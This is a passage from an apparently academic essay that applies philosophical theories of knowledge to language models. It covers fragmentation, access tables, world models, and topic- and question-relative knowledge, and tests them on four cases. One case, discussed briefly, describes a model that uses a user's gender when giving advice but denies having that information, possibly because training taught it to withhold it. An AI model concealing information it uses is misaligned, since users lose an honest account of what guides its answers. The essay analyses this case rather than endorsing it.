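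Stalnaker therefore added fragmentation, the idea that one person can have several belief states at once, each of which guides behaviour in different situations. In Bjerring and Tang's example, one fragment contains the information that it is raining, and another that AC Milan's game will be cancelled if it rains. If the person doesn't combine the two, they can believe both and still set off for the stadium.

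He also describes a simple machine, which *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* examines in detail. Component A receives one whole number and component B another, and each registers whether its number is odd or even. Together, their states determine whether the sum is odd or even. But while A and B are unconnected, the machine has no output that distinguishes even sums from odd ones. Stalnaker then adds component C, which takes the outputs of A and B and signals "odd" when exactly one of the numbers is odd. Both versions carry the information about whether the sum is odd or even, but only the version with C has access to this information, because only that one can do something that varies with it.

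A probe on a language model's hidden states resembles component C, but researchers attach it from outside, and no later layer receives its output. If nothing in the model extracts the answer as the probe does, then only the model and probe together have access to it.

### A table of what is available for which task

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, begin with the reverse phone books that computer hackers prized in the early 1980s. A reverse phone book contains the same listings as an ordinary one but orders them by number instead of by name. A hacker who had a number and wanted the owner's name could look it up at once in the reverse book, but would have had to read through hundreds of pages of the ordinary one.

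Memory can work the same way. Elga and Rayo imagine Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H, but he can't produce her name when someone asks who lives there. We would wrongly predict that he can answer both questions if we said that he believes Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, and that he can answer neither if we said that he doesn't believe it. Elga and Rayo conclude that a description of Jack's mind has to state what information he can access under which conditions.

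They do this with an access table. Each row pairs a situation in which the agent has to choose something with the information that is immediately available to the agent in that situation. Together with what the agent wants, the row predicts what the agent will do. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo make this precise by giving each row *c* its own probability function P*c* over possible worlds. In the simplest version, an agent in situation *c* should choose the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

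EU*c*(*a*) = Σ*w* P*c*(*w*) · U(*a*, *w*)

Here U(*a*, *w*) is how good action *a* would be if *w* were the actual world, and the sum runs over all the worlds. Standard decision theory is the special case where the agent's table has only one row.

An access table handles the model that names both Berlin and Hamburg as Germany's capital well, because each wording of the question gets its own row. The table is also more informative than calling the model confused. Elga and Rayo make this point with a witness who picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups but helps a sketch artist draw a fat, beardless face. The word "confused" would apply equally well to a witness who did the reverse.

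The table below does this for the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk. The rows for the direct and reverse questions follow Calderon and colleagues' example. The other rows are illustrations, and a real model could differ on any of them.

| Situation | Information available |
| --- | --- |
| Direct question: where did Oasis play their first gig? | Oasis first played at the Boardwalk |
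| Reverse question: which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk? | Nothing that helps |
| Multiple choice: the reverse question with four bands to choose from, including Oasis | Oasis first played at the Boardwalk |
| The reverse question, with thinking before the answer | Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, if the thinking mentions Oasis |
| A decision: choose a stop for a tour of places in Oasis's history | Oasis first played at the Boardwalk |

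Multiple choice may help because the options include the word "Oasis", from which the model can recall the club. In a similar example from Elga and Rayo, a crossword solver who needs an English word ending in "MT" may be stuck, although she knows the word "dreamt" and how to spell it. If asked whether "dreamt" ends in "MT", she says yes at once. A model could also pick the right option by guessing, so filling in this row requires asking several questions or reshuffling the options.

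A model can supply the missing word itself by thinking. It might list Manchester bands of the period, reach Oasis, and then recall where they first played. Elga and Rayo describe human reasoning similarly. When a person turns their attention to a new sentence, they gain access to further information, which remains available for the next step. This is almost literally true of a language model, because its thinking becomes part of the text it continues. Experiments are needed to measure how much thinking improves recall in practice.

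The decision in the last row starts from the band, as the direct question does. If the task were to choose music for an evening in memory of the Boardwalk, the model would have to recall the band from the club, and it might well fail. Success at a practical task therefore depends on the direction of recall, just as success at answering questions does, and is not a higher grade of knowledge.

Elga and Rayo want whoever builds a table to choose enough rows to capture the agent's behaviour, but few enough to describe it systematically. A row for every possible wording would only repeat the test results, and a single row for "questions about Oasis" would hide the failure. The tables also don't specify how a model produces its answers, so a GPT model and a Qwen model could have the same table even though the two families recall facts with different layers.

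### From rows to knowledge

To turn an access table into a theory of knowledge, we need to add at least a truth condition, because Elga and Rayo use "information" for false information as well as true. We also need to specify how many rows must contain a fact before the agent knows it.

The simplest requirement is that at least one row contain the fact. David Lewis tentatively accepted a similar rule for knowledge, but Elga and Rayo reject the equivalent rule for belief, and it seems too generous. If a user asks "Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, didn't they?", a model can agree because the question contains the answer. Requiring every row to contain the fact seems too strict, because it would mean that Jack doesn't know where Beatrice Ogden lives even though he could deliver a letter to her.

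Elga and Rayo instead treat belief and knowledge as features of the whole table. Their rough guide for belief is that the table should predict enough of the behaviour people ordinarily expect from someone with that belief. They admit that the relationship is messy, and "enough" has no precise threshold. This vagueness is tolerable for people, because we have a fair idea of what to expect from someone who knows an address. Our expectations of language models are much less settled, so naming the tasks for which a model has the fact is usually more informative than arguing about whether it has passed the threshold.

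### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

Two models could have the same table for different reasons. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, distinguish two kinds of knowledge on this basis. A system has *instrumental knowledge* when it responds successfully to a wide enough range of prompts, with answers that are often approximately true and relevant. It has *worldly knowledge* when it reaches its answers with a world model, an internal structure whose parts and causal relations match those of the things it represents. For example, people can work out from their grasp of how objects move that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball.

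Yildirim and Paul think that language models have instrumental knowledge. In their view, training on text teaches a model to recognise what task a passage poses, because the text that follows depends on the task. For example, a summary tends to follow "TL;DR". Their best example of instrumental knowledge with little worldly knowledge is machine translation. A program could learn how phrases in one language correspond to phrases in another without representing the objects the phrases describe.

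Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it was right every time. When they replaced "ball" with "sphere" and "box" with "cube", GPT-4 wrongly answered in eight of ten attempts that it is easier to balance a cube on a sphere. The physical situation hadn't changed, so a model that used a representation of the objects should have given the same answer. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 may have compared how plausible the phrases were, which works better for common phrases than for rare ones. This is one pair of questions put to a model from 2023, so it illustrates the distinction but is weak evidence about language models in general.

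There is better evidence that prediction can produce a world model, though in a small domain. Yildirim and Paul describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small language model on more than a million sequences of random legal moves from the board game Othello. The model's only task was to predict legal moves, and it learned to do so reliably. Researchers could also read the state of all 64 squares from its hidden states with a simple linear decoder. When Li and colleagues altered the model's representation of the board, its predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board.

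Yildirim and Paul are cautious about extending this result to ordinary language. Text about the world doesn't cover its subject as densely as a million games cover Othello, and it doesn't have a separate token for each basic part of the situation, as a record of moves does. They also cite a study of colour words in which distances between a model's representations correlated at only about 0.2 with distances between the colours as people perceive them, even though colour is a fairly simple domain that people write about a lot. Yildirim and Paul expected better models to do better, but thought that in most realistic settings models would mainly have instrumental knowledge, with partial worldly knowledge behind it.

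Worldly knowledge would explain why the rows of an access table agree. If a model represented the first Oasis gig as a single event involving a band, a club and a date, then given any one of these, it could presumably retrieve the others. A model that can retrieve the club from the band but not the band from the club seems to lack such a representation, or at least a way to use it. But failure in one direction doesn't prove that worldly knowledge is missing, since Jack has as good a world model as anyone and can't name the person in 23-H.

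In a reply to Yildirim and Paul, Goddu, Noë and Thompson reject the whole project. They object that it treats language models as agents when they are only models, and that it assumes a capacity for prediction could yield an understanding of causes. In their comparison, a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic, because the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use these things. The Othello result is relevant to the objection about prediction because it shows that training on prediction alone can produce a structured representation. It doesn't settle whether such a representation amounts to understanding causes, because the rules of Othello are much simpler than physics. The objection about agents doesn't depend on experiments of this kind, and any use-based account has to answer it.

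### Which uses count

We could write an access table for a phone book, with names that lead quickly to numbers and numbers that lead only slowly to names. But the information is accessible to whoever looks things up in it, and the phone book itself knows nothing. Elga and Rayo say that access tables represent behaviour only for agents who use their information in the right way to further their goals. On a use-based account, then, a knower must have goals and use the information to pursue them.

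Counting any effect inside a system as use would make the definition of knowledge too broad. When a person catches a virus she has never heard of, her immune system detects it and responds. Her body uses the information that the virus is present, but she doesn't know that it is. Likewise, one layer of a language model may respond to a feature that an earlier layer computed, and later layers may cancel the effect before it changes anything the model does.

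A better requirement is that the information helps the whole system with a task it is performing. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with visual agnosia, a disorder of visual recognition caused by brain damage, who can't say how a slot is tilted or hold a card to match its angle. If someone asks her to put the card in the slot, she turns it correctly as she reaches out. This counts as use because posting the card is something she does as a whole person. The altered boards in Li and colleagues' experiment also meet the requirement, since they changed the model's predicted moves, and prediction was its entire task.

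Goddu and colleagues could reply that predicting moves is a task only for the people who set it. This fairly describes a bare model that continues text, and it resembles Shanahan's view of such models. The reply is less convincing for a system that keeps a plan, looks things up, and revises the plan when a step fails. Such a system still received its goals from someone else, but employees also receive goals from others, and they can still know things. For the test cases, we need only assume that the model has the task of helping a user and that its answers succeed or fail at that task.

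### How much effort retrieval may take

Elga and Rayo call information "accessible" only if it is immediately available, but the agent need not already have it written out in memory. In an analogy they borrow from Rohit Parikh, a customer who wants a book quickly doesn't care whether the shop has it in stock or prints it on demand. By this standard, people know that 1,006 is larger than 12 even if they have never compared the two numbers. A language model could similarly have access to a fact by putting it together from several parts of its weights, as long as the answer came promptly.

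We plainly don't know some things until we work them out. A person can know a method for calculating pi without knowing its twelfth digit. Schwarz offers a less clear example. He explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits *a* and *b* equals 10*a* + *b*, which is 9*a* + (*a* + *b*), and 9*a* is always divisible by 3. According to Schwarz, she already knew every step, and the explanation only made explicit what she had known all along. It would be just as natural to say that she learned something from it.

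The difference between retrieving a fact and deriving it matters because language models can think for a long time. A model can multiply two large numbers step by step, and nobody would say that it knew the product beforehand. The location of a band's first gig, however, can't be derived from rules. Suppose that a model without a search tool can reliably identify bands from the locations of their first gigs after several pages of thinking. Its thinking added no outside information, so its weights must have encoded those facts, or other facts from which it could infer them. For instance, the model might reason that a famous band that started out in a Manchester club was probably Oasis. A researcher would have to rule out this kind of informed guess before concluding that the model had retrieved the fact itself.

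Long thinking can therefore show that information was in the weights without settling whether the model knew the fact before it started. How much thinking time is acceptable depends on the task. In an example from Elga and Rayo, Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. Watson knows axioms and rules from which he could derive the solution in an afternoon, but they don't help him seconds before noon. Reading the note on which Moriarty has left the answer would. Similarly, a model that needs a minute to recall a dosage has the information for the purpose of writing a report, but perhaps not for advising a paramedic during a call. Each row of a model's access table should therefore state how much thinking the model was allowed.

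More time doesn't help if the system can't recognise the right answer when it produces it. A model that lists every British band it can name will include Oasis, but it hasn't retrieved the fact unless it can also pick out Oasis as the band that started at the Boardwalk. Gemma might produce "Volvo Buses" if researchers drew a million samples instead of 1,000, but if it still ranked "BMW" higher, the extra samples would not have given it access to the right answer.

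### Whether fragmentation credits thinkers with too much

Fragmentation divides a mind into several belief states, but each is still a set of possible worlds. Bjerring and Tang point out that this leaves a smaller version of the original problem, which they call local omniscience: someone who knows premises and the necessary rules of inference within a single fragment also knows, within that fragment, every conclusion that follows by those rules. Fragmentation can explain a failure to draw a conclusion only when the premises and rules are spread across different fragments, and often they don't seem to be. A chess player uses the rules and the position for the same purpose, winning, and can still miss a checkmate in two moves.

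*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* shows how the argument applies to access tables. Suppose that in situation *c* an agent can see that sentence *s*1 entails *s*2 and that *s*2 entails *s*3. On Elga and Rayo's account, the probability function for that row must then give each conclusion at least as much probability as its premise:

P*c*(*s*1) ≤ P*c*(*s*2) ≤ P*c*(*s*3)

It follows that P*c*(*s*1) ≤ P*c*(*s*3). The same reasoning applies to every possible world, so the row already includes the entailment from *s*1 to *s*3. The table therefore predicts that the agent can see this entailment too. But people often manage each of two easy steps without seeing the conclusion that follows from them.

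Elga and Rayo use many rows because they knew that a single probability function could not respect only the obvious entailments. Which entailments are obvious in a row depends on the sentences the agent is attending to there. Their critics reply that a person can attend to both steps at once. A defender could add another row whenever the agent fails, but then the table would record the failure without explaining it.

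Language models illustrate the objection clearly. A user can put all the premises of a puzzle in one prompt, and a model may answer questions about each premise correctly but still get the conclusion wrong, even though everything it needs is available for the same task. However, the objection applies to one way of filling in the right-hand column. Elga and Rayo prefer to fill it with possible worlds, but they say the table would also work with more finely divided propositions, so that a row could contain the premises without the conclusion. With that change, the table is still a good record of what a model can do, but it no longer offers a solution to the problem of logical omniscience, and that solution was a large part of its appeal to philosophers. Others have tried to solve the problem by making knowledge depend on a topic or a question.

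*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* offers a rival explanation, that thinkers have a limited ability to process what they represent. It describes a device with two components that each hold a formula and a third that computes whether one formula entails the other. The device can detect that *s*1 entails *s*2 and that *s*2 entails *s*3, but fail to detect that *s*1 entails *s*3 because that entailment is too hard for the third component to compute. This explanation doesn't require the device to have separate belief states. Schwarz similarly objects that fragmentation doesn't predict that people can often combine two or three facts but not seven or eight. He compares the mind to a database in which the relevant part may be poorly indexed, or may store information in a format that is hard to convert into the one needed.

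Processing limits better explain many failures in language models, because we know something about the processing. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps before it produces the next token. Thinking helps because the model can write down an intermediate result and start again from there. The processing view also makes sense of the one-way fact about Oasis. In Beckmann's idealised transformer, the feature for Michael Jordan activates the feature for basketball, but this does not enable the model to get from basketball to Jordan. If the weights link Oasis to the Boardwalk in the same one-way fashion, the model is like the hacker with the ordinary phone book, except that it may not be able to read every page.

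An access table shows what a model can do with a fact, and a processing explanation shows why, so both can be right about the same model. But they can lead to different verdicts on whether the model has the fact. Someone who thinks in terms of fragments will say that the model has it in one state and lacks it in another. On the processing view, the model may have the fact without qualification but be bad at retrieving it.

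### The four test cases

| Case | Does the model know the fact, if knowledge is information available for use? |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Oasis, one direction only | Yes for tasks that start from the band, no for tasks that start from the club |
| 2. Volvo bus, probe only | No, unless the model itself uses what the probe reads |
| 3. Museum notice, ignored | Not for answering the question; possibly for other tasks |
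| 4. User's gender, used and denied | Yes for giving advice, if information need not vary with the user |

This account handles Case 1 better than the other cases. The model is like Jack, and we don't have to choose between saying that it knows where Oasis first played and saying that it doesn't. If we had to choose, we should probably say that it knows, because people would say this of Jack. But the answer would change if the reverse direction were the one that mattered, as it would for a model that wrote plaques for old music venues.

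In Case 2, the information is in Gemma's hidden states, but so far only the researchers have used it. The use-based account agrees here with the theories that require belief, but for a simpler reason, which is that Gemma isn't known to do anything with the right answer. The verdict would change if the same internal state led Gemma to reject a wrong manufacturer in some other task, such as checking a parts order. Gemma would then have access to the fact for that task, even though it still couldn't name the company.

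On this account, knowledge is an ability, so whether the model in Case 3 knows what the museum notice says depends on what it could have done. One wrong answer doesn't prove that it lacks the ability, especially when the program chooses its words partly at random. If the model answers "five" every time, it doesn't have the information for the purpose of stating the closing time. It might still repeat the notice word for word when asked what the notice says, which the visitor who walked past the sign without reading it couldn't do. Under a standard theory, we have to decide whether such a model believes the notice, whereas an access table can have a separate row for each request.

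Case 4 resembles the patient with the card and the slot, because the information guides what the model does but is missing from what it says. Elga and Rayo mention that most cyclists are in a similar position. To turn right, a cyclist usually begins by steering left, yet most will say the opposite if asked. But cyclists are mistaken about what they do, whereas the model may be concealing information it has. An access table predicts behaviour only in combination with the agent's aims, so the model's denial fits two different rows. Further denials could not settle whether the information about the user is unavailable when someone asks for it directly, or is available and training has given the model the aim of withholding it.

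The verdict on Case 4 also depends on what counts as information. Stalnaker's machine has access to a fact only if its output varies with that fact. A model that treats every user as a woman fails this test, as it failed Nozick's, so by Stalnaker's standard it has no information about the user to conceal. Under Elga and Rayo's looser notion, which allows even false information, the model has access.

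## Knowledge that depends on the topic or the question

An access table lists the information a knower has for each task. If that information is a set of possible worlds, no row can distinguish "2 + 2 = 4" from Fermat's Last Theorem, because both are true in every possible world. Some philosophers respond that knowing a fact also requires grasping its topic, while others propose that people know a fact only as the answer to some question. Both proposals were made with people in mind, so applying them to Oasis or the museum is only an illustration.

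### Contents with two parts

Berto, in *Hyperintensionality and Overfitting*, sets out a theory that he developed with Peter Hawke. It gives the content of a sentence *A* two parts, which are the set of worlds in which *A* is true, |*A*|, and the topic of *A*, *t*(*A*):

content of *A* = ⟨|*A*|, *t*(*A*)⟩

"2 + 2 = 4" and "Equilateral triangles are equiangular" are true in the same possible worlds, but only the second is about triangles, so they have different contents. Philosophers call a distinction hyperintensional if it separates contents that are true in exactly the same worlds.

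Topics can be parts of other topics, as arithmetic is part of mathematics, and they can combine into larger ones. Philosophers disagree about what topics are. Some identify the topic "the number of stars" with the question of how many stars there are, while others build topics out of objects or situations. Berto's theory needs only rules for combining them. The most important rule is that "not", "and" and "or" add no topic of their own. "Grass is not green" is about the same thing as "Grass is green". If ⊕ combines two topics, then:

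*t*(not *A*) = *t*(*A*)

*t*(*A* and *B*) = *t*(*A* or *B*) = *t*(*A*) ⊕ *t*(*B*)

The content of *A* includes the content of *B* when *A* entails *B* and the topic of *A* contains the topic of *B*. So "Midori is tall and thin" includes "Midori is tall". But "Midori is tall" entails "Midori is tall or a footballer" without including it, because "Midori is tall" isn't about football.

Timothy Williamson objects that theories like this one overfit. In statistics, a model overfits when it has so many adjustable parts that it can match any data, including mistakes. Williamson thinks that our intuitions about such sentences contain mistakes. People tend to accept "Richard brought it about that Edward was a king" but reject the same sentence with "a male monarch" in place of "a king". He takes the two phrases to mean the same, so superficial wording seems to mislead people. Berto replies that wording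 can't be the whole explanation, because "2 + 2 = 4" and "3 + 3 = 6" are equally simple and familiar, and people still take them to say different things. This is a good reason to think that their contents differ, but it doesn't yet show that differences in topic explain why someone knows one fact and not another.

### Grasping the topic

Rossi and Rosenkranz (2025), in *Topic-sensitivity and the hyperintensionality of knowledge*, state the simplest version of the resulting account of knowledge as follows:

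S knows *A* if and only if *E* ⊆ |*A*| and *t*(*A*) ⊑ τ

Here *E* is the set of worlds that S's information leaves open, τ is the combination of all the topics S grasps, and ⊑ means "is part of". S knows *A* when S's information rules out every world in which *A* is false and the topic of *A* is part of what S grasps. Hawke, Aybüke Özgün and Berto have a version for fragmented minds, which applies both conditions within each fragment and counts S as knowing *A* if S knows it in at least one fragment.

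If Aisha knows that Midori is tall and thin, she also knows that Midori is tall, because her information rules out the worlds in which Midori isn't tall and she grasps the topic. But if Aisha has never heard of topology, she doesn't know that either Midori is tall or a certain claim about topological spaces is true. Her information guarantees that this sentence is true, but she doesn't grasp the topic of its second half. On this account, a child can also know that 2 + 2 = 4 without knowing Fermat's Last Theorem, because the theorem is about powers, which the child has never encountered.

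An undergraduate who understands powers is a harder case. Nobody's information leaves open a world in which the theorem is false, and the undergraduate grasps its topic, so the clause implies that the undergraduate knows the theorem even without having seen a proof. Defenders of the account accept this as an idealisation. They model thinkers who grasp a limited range of topics but have unlimited logical ability.

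This idealisation suits language models badly. A large model can discuss almost any topic that people write about, so the topic condition would rarely exclude anything. It might exclude sentences about a disease discovered after the model's training ended. But the condition can't explain why a model that writes fluently about prime numbers fails to prove a theorem about them. On this account, the model is nearly omniscient in mathematics, which is the result the account was supposed to avoid.

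### What a prompt puts a model in a position to know

A version of the account that fits language models better takes a single body of information and asks what someone could know on the basis of it. Berto and Hawke, in *Knowability Relative to Information* (2018), start from the platitude that what a person can know depends on the information they have. Their formula, K[*A*]*B*, means that someone whose total information is *A* is in a position to know *B*. It is true at a world *w* under these conditions:

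K[*A*]*B* if and only if *f*(*A*, *w*) ⊆ |*B*| and *t*(*B*) ⊑ *t*(*A*)

The set *f*(*A*, *w*) contains the worlds that remain open given the knowledge that *A* can provide at *w*. It must contain every world where *A* is true, so *B* is knowable on the basis of *A* only if *A* entails *B*. The topic of *B* must also be part of the topic of *A*.

We can treat a prompt as the body of information *A*. If the prompt is a notice that the museum closes at four on Sundays, the model is in a position to know the closing time from the prompt. It isn't in a position to know from the prompt that Berlin is the capital of Germany, even if its weights encode this, because the notice isn't about Germany. This distinction is useful to anyone who wants to find out what can be known from a document and so asks a model to answer only from it. A correct answer from the weights would not meet that request.

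On this account, adding information can take away knowledge. Suppose a second document in the prompt wrongly states that the notice contains a printing error. The prompt still includes the true sentence about four o'clock, but a careful reader could no longer know the closing time from it. This also helps with the Kripke–Harman dogmatism paradox, an argument that someone who knows a fact may ignore all later evidence against it because any such evidence must be misleading. Berto and Hawke say their account accommodates plausible responses to the paradox, including the response that later evidence can destroy the knowledge.

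Berto and Hawke allow information to be false, so K[*A*]*B* can be true when *B* is false, as Rossi and Rosenkranz point out. The formula guarantees only that *B* is true if *A* is true. If a prompt wrongly states that the museum closes at three, that closing time may therefore count as knowable relative to the prompt. The model still wouldn't know it, because nobody can know a falsehood. To judge whether the model knows something from a prompt, we have to check separately that the prompt is true.

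Berto and Hawke also use the topic condition to reply to sceptics. In an example from Berto, Aisha learns from her fuel gauge, which reads empty, that her car is out of fuel. If the car is out of fuel, it can't be true that the car has fuel and the gauge is stuck. But she surely can't learn that from the gauge. According to Berto, the reading provides information about the fuel but not about whether the gauge works. Similarly, a reader can learn the closing time from the museum notice, but not that the notice isn't misprinted.

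Bjerring and Skipper, in *Hyperintensionality and Topicality*, think this reply is incomplete. Berto and Hawke's account keeps the principle that if *B* and "if *B*, then *C*" are both knowable from the same information, then *C* is knowable from it too. Anyone can work out that if the car is out of fuel, then it does not have both fuel and a stuck gauge. If this conditional is knowable from the gauge reading, Aisha is in a position to know that the car does not have both, which the reply said she couldn't know.

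Berto and Hawke could answer that the gauge reading isn't about stuck gauges, so the conditional isn't knowable on that basis. They say elsewhere that news of a grandmother's illness would be an odd basis for knowing that 2 + 2 = 4. Bjerring and Skipper think this sounds odd only because it suggests that someone needed the news to do the sum. For language models, the dispute is about whether the weights count as part of the information. The prompt alone may contain nothing about arithmetic, but a model's total information always includes whatever its weights make available, and the topic of that information is very broad.

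### Shapy the knot

Rossi and Rosenkranz's main objection concerns a shape they call Shapy. Shapy is a trefoil knot, a simple closed loop with three crossings. All trefoil knots are chiral, which means you can't turn one into its mirror image by moving and rotating it. This is a necessary truth, but finding it out takes expert testimony, serious mathematics or a lot of mental rotation. Someone could know that Shapy is a trefoil knot without knowing that it is chiral.

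Berto and Hawke's account allows for this if the person's information isn't about chirality. Now suppose that the person's information makes only a weaker claim knowable, that Shapy is a trefoil knot or chiral. If *T* and *C* stand for the two claims, every world in |*T*| is also in |*C*|, so:

|*T* or *C*| = |*T*| ∪ |*C*| = |*C*|

The weaker claim, that Shapy is a trefoil knot or chiral, is therefore true in exactly the same worlds as the claim that Shapy is chiral. It also mentions chirality, so its topic contains the topic of that claim. On the account, anyone in a position to know the weaker claim is also in a position to know that Shapy is chiral, but someone in a position to know the stronger claim, that Shapy is a trefoil knot, may not be. This can't be right, because knowing a weaker claim shouldn't put anyone in a position to know more than knowing a stronger one does, and understanding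 the word "chiral" isn't enough to learn that trefoil knots are chiral.

Hawke, Özgün and Berto had suggested that similar problems arise because people confuse knowing a conjunction with knowing each of its parts, perhaps in different fragments. That doesn't help here, since "trefoil knot or chiral" isn't a conjunction. A more promising suggestion is to add impossible worlds, including one in which Shapy is a trefoil knot but not chiral. If the person's information doesn't rule out that world, they can know that Shapy is a trefoil knot or chiral without knowing that Shapy is chiral.

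*Question-relative knowledge for minimally rational agents* (Silva 2024) develops this repair using Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is true, it is true in the same possible worlds as "Goldbach's conjecture is true or it isn't", and the two have the same topic. Without the repair, every mathematician who knows the trivial disjunction would therefore know the conjecture. Silva adds an impossible world in which the conjecture is false and which the mathematicians can't rule out. The disjunction is true in that world too, so they know it without knowing the conjecture.

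Rossi and Rosenkranz accept that impossible worlds block their original example, but they think the problem returns. Suppose that someone's total information is that Sam knows that Shapy is a trefoil knot. Now add that Shapy is either chiral or not. This adds no information, but it makes chirality part of the topic. Unless the theory includes a world with a trefoil knot that isn't chiral, the person is now in a position to know that Shapy is chiral. The theory would need similar worlds for every necessary connection that isn't obvious. If its defenders choose these worlds by first deciding what people can know, the theory no longer explains why people can know it. I think this is the most damaging objection to the account, because the theory's results then depend almost entirely on the impossible worlds and very little on the topics.

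Bjerring and Skipper raise a further problem. Cicero and Tully were the same man, so on Berto's view "Cicero was a great orator" and "Tully was a great orator" have the same topic and are true in the same worlds. But someone who has heard only the name "Cicero" seems to know only the first. Defenders could say that this person knows both facts without realising it, or they could let topics depend on what the person knows about the names. The second option would help with a language model that recalls facts about someone under one name but not another, but Berto seems to want to avoid making topics depend on the knower.

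The other problem is logical complexity. The words "not", "and" and "or" add no topic, so a simple sentence has the same content as any equivalent sentence built from it with these words, however long. But a person could be sure of the simple sentence and baffled by the long one. Silva thinks that someone who gets lost in a string of negations has only failed to work out what the sentence means. Stalnaker found this explanation insufficient for logic students, and Bjerring and Skipper think it is insufficient here too. Limits on processing explain such failures better, and a theory of topics doesn't describe those limits.

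### Who stole the diamonds?

On the other proposal, whether someone knows something depends on the question being considered. Jonathan Schaffer has defended this view with several co-authors, and Glanzberg's *Sources of Context-Dependence* examines their main example. Claire has stolen some diamonds from a safe that also held other things. Ann finds Claire's fingerprints all over the safe and says, "I know that Claire stole the diamonds." This sounds true if she and Ben were wondering who stole the diamonds, but false if they were wondering what Claire stole. Glanzberg notes that some experimental work supports these judgments.

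The two questions set the same answer against different alternatives. The alternatives to Claire are other thieves, and the fingerprints are good evidence against them. The alternatives to the diamonds are the other things in the safe, such as rubies, and fingerprints on the door don't show which of these Claire took. Glanzberg builds this into a definition of "know":

S knows *P* if and only if best(*R*) ⊆ *P*

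Here *R* is the set of relevant worlds, and best(*R*) contains the worlds in *R* that best fit S's evidence. The definition applies only if S believes *P* and *R* includes every world compatible with what S believes. The question under discussion helps determine which other worlds belong in *R*.

Glanzberg also shows that the two situations differ in more than the question. English speakers stress "Claire" when answering who stole the diamonds and "diamonds" when answering what Claire stole, and linguists usually treat these as different sentences. Ann's background knowledge also differs. When the question is who stole the diamonds, she already knows that somebody did, perhaps because someone is demanding a ransom. When the question is what Claire stole, she knows only that Claire stole something. If Ann merely suspects a theft and Ben asks who, if anyone, stole the diamonds, her claim to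 know becomes false, because for all she can tell, nobody stole them and Claire opened the safe to take out some rubies. So the difference between the two situations comes partly from what Ann knew beforehand and only partly from the question.

Silva makes knowledge explicitly relative to a question. A question divides possible worlds into groups, one for each answer, and excludes any world that fits none of them. S knows *A* relative to a question *Q* when *A* is true in every world in *Q*'s groups that S's information doesn't rule out. S knows *A* without qualification when S knows it relative to at least one question. The same sentence can answer several questions, as "Jane is a lawyer" can answer both "Is Jane a lawyer?" and "What is Jane's profession?"

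### Knowledge and the speaker's situation

Someone who says that Ann knows who stole the diamonds but doesn't know what Claire stole can mean "know" in the same way both times. Contextualists go further and hold that the speaker's situation can affect whether a sentence with "know" is true. In an example by Keith DeRose, a driver plans to deposit a cheque on Friday afternoon, sees a long queue at the bank and considers coming back on Saturday. He was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. If little depends on the deposit, he can truly say he knows the bank will be open. If a large cheque he has written will bounce unless he makes the deposit, and someone points out that banks change their hours, he seems to speak truly if he says he doesn't know. His evidence is the same in both cases, but the standard for "know" is stricter when more is at stake.

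Suppose a language model gives a drug's correct dosage in 97 of 100 attempts. A quiz writer says that the model knows the dosage, and a nurse says that it doesn't. A contextualist can accept both statements, even though both are about the same model with the same access table. This is an attractive way to settle some arguments, but the nurse would learn more from the 97 percent figure. Glanzberg also reports that people's intuitions about such cases are delicate, that experiments have not been very successful at confirming them, and that nobody has explained how the stakes change what the sentence means.

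Glanzberg thinks the evidence that questions matter is stronger, but he concludes that it may reveal little about knowledge in particular. Questions and stress influence how we interpret many kinds of sentence, not just those with "know".

### Oasis and the two questions

"Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" and "The Boardwalk was where Oasis played their first gig" are true in the same worlds. On the usual way of building topics, they also share a topic, because they are about the same band, club and event. The topic-sensitive account therefore gives them a single content, which the model in Case 1 either knows or doesn't. Giving them different topics, such as the career of Oasis and the history of the Boardwalk, wouldn't change the verdict, because a model that can discuss both topics grasps both. The version with fragments can separate the two directions, but only by giving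 one fragment information that another lacks, so the difference in information explains the failure without any appeal to topic.

The question-relative view looks better suited to this case.

| Question | True answer | Alternatives to rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where did Oasis play their first gig? | The Boardwalk | Oasis first played somewhere else |
| Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk? | Oasis | Another famous band did, and Oasis didn't |

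We can say that the model knows the fact relative to the question about the club but not the one about the band. This matches what the model does, and we don't have to choose between "knows" and "doesn't know".

It is less clear that the view explains the failure. In any possible world where another band started at the Boardwalk and Oasis didn't, Oasis started somewhere else. So if the model's information rules out every world in which Oasis started somewhere else, it also rules out all the alternatives for the reverse question. Dividing the same possible worlds in two ways is not enough to separate the two directions. Ann's case is different, because a world in which Claire took only rubies isn't an alternative when everyone agrees that somebody stole the diamonds.

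Silva's theory can avoid this problem in two ways. First, it can let the available information change with the question. Silva suggests this amendment to allow for people who lose knowledge when they learn something new. The result is close to an access table with one row for each question. Second, the theory can use incomplete worlds, which settle some matters and leave others open. For example, in one such world Blur started at the Boardwalk and Oasis didn't, but where Oasis did start is left open. This world answers the reverse question but not the direct one. If the model can't rule it out, the model lacks knowledge relative to the reverse question alone. Both approaches give the right verdict, but we couldn't have used either to predict that the model would fail to name the band given the club, rather than the club given the band.

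Under Silva's rule for unqualified knowledge, the model also knows where Oasis first played, since one question is enough. This makes the rule rather easy to satisfy. If someone asks whether Oasis first played at the Boardwalk or on the Moon, a model could pick the right answer while knowing almost nothing about the band. A knowledge claim of this kind therefore needs to state the question and its alternatives.

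### The other test cases

| Case | Topic-sensitive account | Question-relative account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Oasis, one direction only | The same verdict for both directions, unless the model is fragmented | Yes for "where?", no for "which band?" |
| 2. Volvo bus, probe only | Depends on whether the hidden states count as Gemma's information | No, relative to "which company makes it?" |
| 3. Museum notice, ignored | In a position to know, but doesn't know | No, relative to "when does it close?" |
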